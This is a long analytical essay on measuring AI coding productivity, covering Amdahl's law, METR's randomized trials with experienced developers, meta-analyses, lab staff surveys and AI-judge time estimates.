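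More generally, if writing code takes a fraction *f* of the working time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). If *f* is 0.3, coding ten times faster speeds up the job by a factor of 1.37, and infinitely fast coding speeds it up by 1.43. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic refers to in the June essay.

The formula implies that Redwood and its critic must make different assumptions about how much of an engineer's week went to writing code before AI. If AI saves 90% of that time, the gain is less than twofold when writing code took less than about 56% of the week, while a fourfold gain requires about 83%. Both calculations assume that every line takes equally long to write. Agents probably took over the easier lines first, in which case writing 90% of the lines saves less than 90% of the time.

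Some work does consist almost entirely of writing code. Google said that agents and engineers had completed one complicated code migration (moving a system to new software) six times faster than was possible a year earlier. By the same formula, at least 83% of the time on such a project must have gone on things that AI now speeds up. That share is plausible for a migration, where much of the work is making similar edits in many places, but unlikely for a staff engineer's whole year.

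Checking the AI's code takes time too. If the engineer with a 40-hour week saves 12 hours of writing but spends five more hours reading what the agent wrote, the speedup falls to 1.21 times. With 12 more hours of reading, there is no speedup. If Cherny worked eight-hour days and did nothing else, he would have had about 20 minutes for each of his 49 pull requests in two days.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms to compare those that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. These firms were not frontier labs, but Anthropic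 reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too.

AI can also help review code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents if it had read every change. People would still have to find the rest. The Next Web, citing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, distinguishes between code that passes its tests and code that is secure and easy to maintain. Tests can run in seconds, but judging security and maintainability takes longer.

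The limit of 1.43 applies only to a fixed amount of work, so it doesn't cover projects that a lab would never have started without agents, like the 800 fixes Anthropic described. It also rises as agents take over some of the other 28 hours. For the researcher who told Owen that AI could automate 60% of their time, the limit would be 2.5. To estimate labour saved, a lab would therefore need the share of its staff's hours that agents have taken over, minus the time spent supervising them. The labs have instead publicized the share of lines, perhaps because software can count lines automatically.

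The share of lines also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. Business Standard reported that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI's share of code rose from somewhere between 70% and 90% to above 90%.

### If AI wrote every line

A share of 100% would mean that nobody at the lab typed code any more, but it would not show whether AI had replaced the code people used to write or added to it. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If they still typed 100 lines and Claude added 700, Claude's share would be 87.5% and it would have replaced nothing. If they typed none, Claude's share would be 100%,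 and 100 of its 800 lines would replace code the engineer used to type.

Programmers have handed a whole layer of coding to software before. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a chip can run, have long produced nearly all of those instructions. Programmers moved to more convenient languages, and demand for programmers grew. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler needs the programmer to specify the whole program, while an AI agent can fill in much of the design from a vague request.

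In the 40-hour example, if writing code took no time and the lab wanted no more work done than before, 70 engineers could do the work of 100. In a group that spent 60% of its time writing code, 40 people could do the work of 100, and in a group that spent 10%, it would take 90. AI writing 100% of the code could therefore threaten most of the jobs in one team and few in another. Amodei's joke about not firing 90% of the engineers is fair, because the share of code written by AI was not a forecast of how many people Anthropic would need.

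Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while the share of code written by AI rose. That growth doesn't show how many people it would have hired without Claude, but it rules out the simplest reading, that each additional percent of code written by AI removes a percent of the staff.

The share may still affect what kind of people a lab wants. Cherny told Nolan that his team now hires mostly generalists, because the model can supply the details that a specialist used to know. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't keep up, a lab could hire more reviewers or let agents approve more of each other's work, and AI would be writing 100% of the code either way.

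## Randomized trials of AI tools with experienced developers

A randomized trial measures how much time AI saves by randomly choosing who gets the tool, or which tasks people may use it for, so that the groups with and without AI are alike on average. Comparing keen users with everyone else is misleading, because keen users may already have been faster programmers, and people tend to use AI on the tasks it suits. Randomization works only if people accept their assignments. Nearly all of them did in early 2025, but by the end of that year a growing number of developers would not give up AI for half of their work.

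### The first trials

The early trials mostly tested code completion. In the best-known one, Peng and colleagues (2023) recruited freelance developers on Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% and that less experienced developers benefited more.

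Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. They randomly gave some of the developers a code-completion tool, and those developers completed 26% more tasks. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), a Brazilian report on the published paper, notes that less experienced developers were keener to adopt the tool and gained more from it. It adds that the researchers warned that the combined figure is uncertain and hides differences between the experiments. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) puts the rise in weekly pull requests at 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

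*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a trial in which 96 full-time Google engineers worked on a complex task typical of a large company. Some had three AI features, which were code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a tool that turns plain-language requests into code. Engineers with the features were about 21% faster than those without them.

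### METR's trial of early 2025

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, doubted that these results applied to experts doing their normal work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a simple web server is unlike most programming jobs and probably resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. The field experiments used real work but counted outputs that AI can inflate. For example, a developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. METR therefore defined each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI on it, then measured how long the task took.

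It recruited 16 developers, partly through its own professional networks, and paid them $150 an hour. Each contributed regularly to a large open-source project, and they had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on, such as bugs and missing features, and broke up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. If AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Otherwise they had to avoid generative AI but could still use a search engine. They recorded their screens, submitted their changes for review in the usual way, and reported the time they had spent before and after the review.

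METR gave the developers basic training and subscriptions to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Quispe and Xu write that all earlier studies of this kind tested completion or chat tools, but METR's developers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the issues where they could use AI.

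They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average, but this overstates the effect, because by bad luck they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. To correct for that, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

where *T* is the time an issue took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. For two issues with the same forecast, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. METR's estimate of β was about 0.17, which makes the multiplier 1.19. Developers therefore took 19% *longer* with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

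The result was unexpected. METR had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, including some from frontier labs, to predict it, and offered to pay them more for accurate answers.

| Who made the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% | 62 minutes |
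| The developers, in advance | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The trial had 16 developers and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so the slowdown could be a fluke or the result of a flawed method. METR checked carefully for flaws. Developers might have misreported their hours, but timing the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from self-reports on the same issues. They might have abandoned difficult issues in one group, but those who finished everything still slowed down by 21%. METR checked 54 recordings for forbidden AI use and found it in three. These checks don't rule out bad luck in which developers or issues ended up in the trial, so the interval matters more than the 19% estimate.

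### Why AI slowed the maintainers down

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five and against six, and could not reach a conclusion about the other ten. It warns that the trial was too small to test any single cause properly.

Two of the five likely causes of the slowdown relate to how well the developers knew their projects. They slowed down more on the kinds of issue they knew best, where they needed little help. They also relied on unwritten knowledge about the project, such as which odd-looking line protects an old feature. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. The other three likely causes are the size of the codebases, the AI's unreliability, and the developers' over-optimism, which may have led them to keep using AI when it wasn't helping.

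The AI's unreliability took up developers' time even when they noticed it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent a bit more time doing nothing visible on screen.

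One participant, the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project that imitates a web browser, completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. With AI, writing a large number of similar tests took him more than four hours instead of the one he had expected. The agent ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, so he kept checking its work and rewriting his instructions. After a while it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some strange way, and he had to restart it. He found the work more engaging than typing the tests himself, but he did not think it was faster. It might have taken even longer without AI, but he did the task only once, so there is no direct comparison.

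Limited skill with the tools is one of the possible causes of the slowdown that METR could not confirm or rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. METR saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but one person is too few to support a conclusion. That developer may have had a better technique, or may have become worse at working without AI.

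Developers may also have done more work on each issue when AI made extras easy to add. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the issue's forecast size, although this difference could easily be chance. But developers who said AI had enlarged their tasks slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would slow down more.

### Feeling faster

The evidence that the developers misjudged their own speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even at the favourable end of METR's confidence interval, AI would have made them 2% slower, but they estimated after the trial that it had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2025) considered presenting only this gap between expectation and result, without emphasising the slowdown.

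Issues that the developers forecast would take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because they never saw the same issue done both ways. Some said that working with AI felt easier, and they may have mistaken that ease for speed. Ease could also be a good reason to keep using the tool, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

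The trial shows that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. This is a problem for studies that measure productivity by asking developers, which is the most common method in the field according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). The trial doesn't provide a correction for other surveys, such as subtracting 39 percentage points, because the error may be smaller for people the tools do help.

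### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with reasons not to trust them.

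| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) states that METR never claimed AI now makes developers 18% more productive, though some people have reported the second trial as proof of this. The 18% estimate comes from ten returning developers, and its confidence interval includes the possibility that AI still slowed them down. That interval also overlaps with the one from the first trial. Six of the original developers did not take part the second time, so their absence could explain part of the shift in AI's effect on task time from +19% to −18%. The larger group of new developers saved hardly any time.

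METR nevertheless thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants, and calls its data only "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Who and what went missing

METR (2026) gives developers' refusal to work without AI as the main reason for its doubts. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more developers than before were unwilling to do that. These are likely the people who expect the most from AI, so their absence lowers the estimated saving, assuming their expectations are at least partly right. One of the original developers was torn between wanting to help with the research and liking AI too much to go without it.

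The developers who signed up chose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Which tasks developers submit can greatly affect the results. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, or 21.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a 5% saving, even if METR randomizes those tasks properly and records the time accurately.

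Lower pay made both problems worse. METR cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI for the sake of a study. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause, but it can't separate the two effects cleanly because the changes happened together.

METR measured the time one person spends on one task, and this method also broke down when some developers started using several agents. A developer may give one task to an agent and work on another until it finishes. Suppose two such tasks each take an hour from start to finish, but overlap so that both are done in 70 minutes. If the developer reports an hour for each, the trial counts 120 minutes of work. If the developer reports only the time spent paying attention, they have to remember how they divided those 70 minutes between the tasks, which is hard.

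METR considered some other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks would look quick and AI would look less useful than it was. Others produced work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation, so the results of the two groups of tasks were not equivalent. Some used agents to attempt different kinds of task, in which case the time saved doesn't measure how much more valuable their work became.

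METR believes the measured saving is probably too low, but that the error is limited because the missing developers and tasks are a minority. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how large the error could be. In the whole dataset, AI reduced the time a task took by 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the possible tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimated reduction to 20%.

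TFD doesn't offer this 20% as a best guess. The analysis gives no margins of error, and TFD chose the one-hour dividing line partly because it produced a larger difference. Still, developers saved a modest 12% on tasks where they expected to save an hour or more, which suggests that their reasons for holding back other tasks may also have been exaggerated. But a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two will leave it out entirely. If that expectation is right, no reweighting of the submitted tasks can recover the 90% saving.

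METR's proposed remedies each have a drawback. Developers might be more likely to follow the rules in shorter, better-paid experiments, but these would cover less of their normal work. Giving everybody the same fixed tasks would prevent people from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be artificial, which METR had set out to avoid. Randomizing by developer, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would ease the problem with tasks but make it harder to recruit the keenest AI users. METR also plans better questionnaires, which would need to account for the errors that its first trial exposed.

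### Combining the trials

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, screened more than 10,000 records and found 14 studies of programmers' productivity that met their criteria, ten of them randomized. To pool studies that measured different things, such as completion time and number of commits (saved changes to code), Maier and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary.

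The overall effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. For example, if a task takes 100 minutes on average without AI, with a standard deviation of 60, AI would save about 20 minutes. The effect varied greatly by setting. It was 0.73 in controlled experiments with set tasks, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same example, AI would save 44 minutes in controlled experiments and less than one minute in open-source projects.

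The average of 0.33 therefore describes few workplaces. If true effects follow a bell curve, the variation between studies that Maier and colleagues report implies that 95% of settings would fall between about −0.6 and +1.25. A lab couldn't tell from this whether to expect a serious slowdown or a large gain. The studies at lower risk of bias had a smaller average effect, 0.08 against 0.50 for the others, although the difference could be chance.

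Maier and colleagues found no growth in the effect as studies accumulated from 2022 to 2025, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. I would not read much into this result, because the method averages each new study with all the older ones, so a sudden improvement in the latest tools would barely change the average.

The reviews and studies that followed in 2026 also reached mixed conclusions. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five, and concluded that the evidence doesn't support simple claims that hold in every context. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reports that some field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests and others found a significant rise. Researchers also disagree about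 who benefits. Novices gained more in the completion trials, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent evidence that gains went mostly to experienced developers.

### From open-source maintainers to lab staff

Like engineers at a frontier lab, the maintainers in METR's trial are skilled, work on large codebases and have to satisfy demanding reviewers. Unwritten knowledge about how a system works probably matters as much at a lab as in an old open-source project.

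But few lab employees know their codebase as well as the maintainers knew theirs. Anthropic has grown so fast that at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had been there for less than two years, whereas METR's first group had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Since familiarity was one of the likely causes of the slowdown, AI should help these newer employees more than it helped the maintainers. They also have far more than 50 hours of practice with agents, and METR could observe only one developer with more than 50 hours.

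The work also differs. Before the first trial ended, METR had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on some of the same projects, while leaving out documentation, tests or the required formatting. An open-source maintainer has to add these, but a researcher who needs a script for one experiment may not have to, and can use the agent's version much sooner. The risk for the researcher is the silent mathematical bug that Owen's interviewee described, which a trial that measures only time would not detect.

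Neither of METR's trials covers the rest of a lab's research. The first used issues of up to two hours and left out reviewing and design discussions, so it can't show whether AI shortens a project that takes months and is partly spent waiting for chips. Both trials also compare AI with no AI, whereas a lab in 2026 is more likely to be choosing between this year's model and the next one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that earlier field experiments share this limitation. A lab could compare the two models by randomly giving some employees the new one a few weeks before the others, and nobody would have to work without AI.

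Lab staff probably save more time with AI than METR's new recruits did, given their tools and shorter history with the code, but the trials don't establish how much more. The trials' reasons for doubting self-reports apply more readily to labs, because lab staff also never see how long the same task would have taken without AI and may have a professional reason to think well of the product.

### Why a perfect estimate would not settle replacement

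Even if a trial proved that AI cuts the time lab engineers spend on their tasks by exactly 18%, the effect on jobs would depend on how much more work the lab wanted at the lower cost. A trial can't measure that, because its participants already have jobs and are studied only for a short time.

A gain for one developer may also shrink when everyone has the tool. If a trial gives AI to half of a company's developers, their extra pull requests go to reviewers who still have a normal load from the other half. Once all the developers have AI, the reviewers may fall behind. Chen and Stratton found a review bottleneck that fits this pattern, although they did not randomize. In their data, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about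 7 days to 10.5. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

The average also doesn't show how the saving is spread across tasks. Suppose AI saves two teams 20% of their working time. On the first team, every task takes 20% less time but still needs an engineer from start to finish. On the second, agents do one task in five with no human help, and the other four take as long as before. Even a perfect trial would report 20% for both, but the second team could stop hiring for any role that consists mainly of tasks its agents now finish alone. Developers in METR's second trial were most reluctant to submit tasks they thought AI could nearly do by itself, so the trial has the least data on the tasks where replacement is most likely to begin.

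## Speed and value: what staff say they gain

When people won't give up AI for an experiment, researchers can still ask them how much they gain from it, but the answer depends heavily on whether the question is about speed or value. Someone may finish today's tasks three times as fast as they could by hand, yet produce work only slightly more valuable than before, because AI has changed which tasks they do.

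### Why speed and value differ

Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work. In the other four, they have an agent build an interactive dashboard of their results, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 76 hours, so the speed uplift is 1.9. But if nobody needed the dashboard, the team got 36 hours of useful work instead of 40, and the value uplift is 0.9.

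The researcher never built the dashboard when it would have taken 40 hours, so it was probably worth less than 40 hours of their usual work. They now choose to spend four hours on it, so they presumably think it is worth at least four. The value uplift is therefore between 1 and 1.9, and the speed uplift is at the top of that range.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, make this argument mathematically and illustrate it with the experience of one of them, who began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. He had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him, so the gain was smaller than the drop from months of work to minutes can make it feel. METR (2026) calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". People do them only because AI has made them quick, and they are worth far less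 than the time they would have taken by hand.

METR illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer used to write four of each a day, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old list of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new list would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. In a more extreme version, AI cuts pull requests from five hours to one.

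| Measure | AI makes pull requests twice as fast | AI makes pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the tasks done before AI | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Gain in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speedup on the tasks done now | 1.5 | 3 |

In both cases, the gain in value falls between the two speedups. The speedup on old tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks overstates it because it counts all the time the work would have taken by hand, though nobody would have done it that way. As AI improves unevenly, the two speedups move further apart, and a question that doesn't specify which list of tasks it means becomes harder to interpret.

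This ordering holds only if people choose their tasks well and know how much time AI saves on each. METR acknowledges that they may not, and its first trial is a good reason for doubt. The open-source maintainers in it kept using AI while it slowed them down, so their value uplift may have been below 1.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. It asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

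One value question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The last asked for a fraction of the value, and METR worded it so that anyone who answered "two months" to the months question should have answered about a half.

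The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and the median speed uplift was 3. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher because of Cadillac tasks, and was surprised that the gap was not larger. It was also surprised that the months and fraction questions gave noticeably different answers, since they were meant to measure the same thing. The difference between 1.4 and 2 may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

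The copies question comes closest to addressing replacement. An answer of two means one person with AI does the work of two without it, but the effect on headcount depends on how much work the employer wants done.

METR also asked for value uplift at three dates. The median respondent recalled 1.3 for March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Developers in METR's first trial, which took place around March 2025, believed they had gained about as much as the survey respondents recalled, but they had actually slowed down. The survey respondents did a wider range of work, so some of them may really have gained. The increase from 1.3 to 2 is perhaps more trustworthy than either number, because an exaggeration that stayed the same from year to year would cancel out, though nobody has shown that it does stay the same.

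Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though its own staff and their contacts were much more willing to. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought more about the subject than their colleagues or hold unusual views. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. It discarded 10 of the 359 responses for inconsistent or impossible answers, but about two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one of its warning signs. Most of its main results did not depend on how strictly it filtered responses, but the median speed uplift did.

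METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They may have known about the gap between perceived and measured speed and corrected for it, or they may have corrected too much. They may also do different work, or find it harder to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, respondents elsewhere would also lower their answers if they knew about the gap.

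METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It suspected two more of overstating because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this showed an increase in output rather than a tenfold increase in value. It had too little information about the other two. Seven people are too few to show how large the error is in a typical answer.

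### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their productivity, without separating speed from value. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. For a year earlier, they recalled using it in 28% of their work and being 20% more productive. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

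Anthropic found that people gained mostly by producing more, and that time spent on each type of task fell only slightly. Some people spent much longer on tasks with Claude, either because they had to clean up its code or because its help encouraged them to keep going on problems they would have given up on. Anthropic couldn't tell where the saved time went. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Anthropic treats this as rough corroboration of the increase in output, although more pull requests don't necessarily mean more valuable work.

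Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. They mentioned dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments too tedious to run by hand. Claude-assisted work was 59% of the total, so this additional work made up about 16% of everything they did. If it was worthless and the productivity estimate included it, the 50% gain would shrink to about 26%. It was probably worth something, since a small tool can speed up later work, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how much.

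A 50% gain is possible even if most respondents can "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, because an engineer who checks every change can still work faster than one who writes the code by hand. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, some as handing off work that needs no checking and others as handing off work that needs only a quick check.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* questionnaire asked for respondents' names and teams, so the answers were not anonymous. To report how much of their work had involved AI a year earlier, respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the averages of those answers are less precise than they look. Just over half of the responses came from posts in internal chat channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more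 likely to respond, and that employees may have exaggerated how much the company's product helps them.

By March 2026, the reported gain was much larger. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, as with no AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. If respondents took the question literally, they were reporting a speedup on old tasks, and by METR's ordering their value uplift would be at least as high.

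It seems more likely that they were thinking of the tasks they do now. A project can stay the same while its tasks change. For example, a researcher who has always studied sparse attention might now add ten more plots and a dashboard. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take by hand. Its own respondents reported a median speed uplift of 3 and a value uplift of at most 2, so a figure of 4 looks more like an answer about speed, perhaps with a better model. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have considered their own biases or the details of the question.

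Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what the figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. By Amdahl's law, even if AI cut the time for some tasks to zero, those tasks would have to have filled at least three-quarters of the week. Redwood thinks this is very unlikely. Its own low-confidence guess is about 1.55x, and it believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

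Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the method. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered everything below 50%. Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them. Four then settled on the lowest option, and one never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but thought the survey's title and the follow-up messages could have made the model look less capable.

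The likely bias in this survey is the opposite of the one in the productivity surveys. Staff knew that Anthropic was using this survey to rule out a dangerous capability, so they may have understated AI's ability to replace a colleague. When asked how much Claude helps them, they may have overstated it because their employer sells Claude. METR recommends neutral wording, bigger samples and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work. Managers see what a team delivers, but they don't see what it would have delivered in the same month without AI.

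### Estimates by AI judges

Another way to estimate the time people save is to have an AI model estimate how long the finished work would have taken by hand. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts (records of a person's exchanges with the agent) that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model summarised each transcript, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the parts that succeeded. METR told the second model to leave out failed attempts, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents.

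To estimate the time people actually spent, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was running several agents. Someone who typed in 12 windows would be counted as spending two hours, and if the judge estimated their work at ten hours, the time saving would be fivefold. The seven people's savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

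METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. In most of the 34 cases with a human estimate, the judge's estimate was longer. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining, and it can't detect when a later session undid the work. It also estimates how long an experienced engineer in general would take, whereas staff mostly work on things they know well and could do faster. Several staff estimated their own daily savings, and every estimate was below the judge's.

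Estimates of time saved are also higher when they include "Cadillac tasks", which are work that a person wouldn't have done without AI. METR found that three and a half of eight pull requests sampled from one person were Cadillac tasks, and that these made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. Removing them would reduce a fivefold saving to about 2.7-fold.

The transcripts also leave out work that people do without Claude Code. If a researcher gets a fourfold time saving during four hours of coding and spends another four hours in meetings, the eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, a 2.5-fold saving overall.

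The person with the highest saving usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. METR's trials gave people one task at a time, so the trials may have missed a real benefit of running agents in parallel. But the tasks people give to a second or third agent may also be their least valuable, and researchers can't separate the two effects using transcripts.

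Epoch AI adapted the method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models from different companies read each merged pull request and estimated how long one engineer would need to write it by hand. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided it evenly among the days when the contributor saved work on that change. A 30-hour pull request with work on two days would add 15 hours to each. Epoch then counted the days when a person's total exceeded what anyone could do by hand.

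| Quarter | Days of work studied | Days judged at 12 hours or more | Days judged at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with more than 24 hours of estimated manual work rose from 2% to 8% in a year, with all of the rise in 2026. The same judges rated every quarter, so a constant error in their estimates would not create a trend, but it could change how much work those days represent. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were twice the true time, the 8.2% would be days with more than 12 hours of manual work, which a determined engineer could sometimes do alone.

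Epoch also calls its estimates an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different, instead of writing the same code by hand. It says METR's check of the AI judge doesn't apply to its own judges, which saw only the code and its description, not the whole conversation with the agent. Even at face value, the estimates for three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter were under 12 hours. Engineers who build one of the leading coding agents therefore seem to have occasional days of very high output among many ordinary ones.

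### What refusing to work without AI reveals

Developers' actions may be better evidence than their estimates. In METR's second trial, for example, developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. METR reports that one of them compared the old way of working to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

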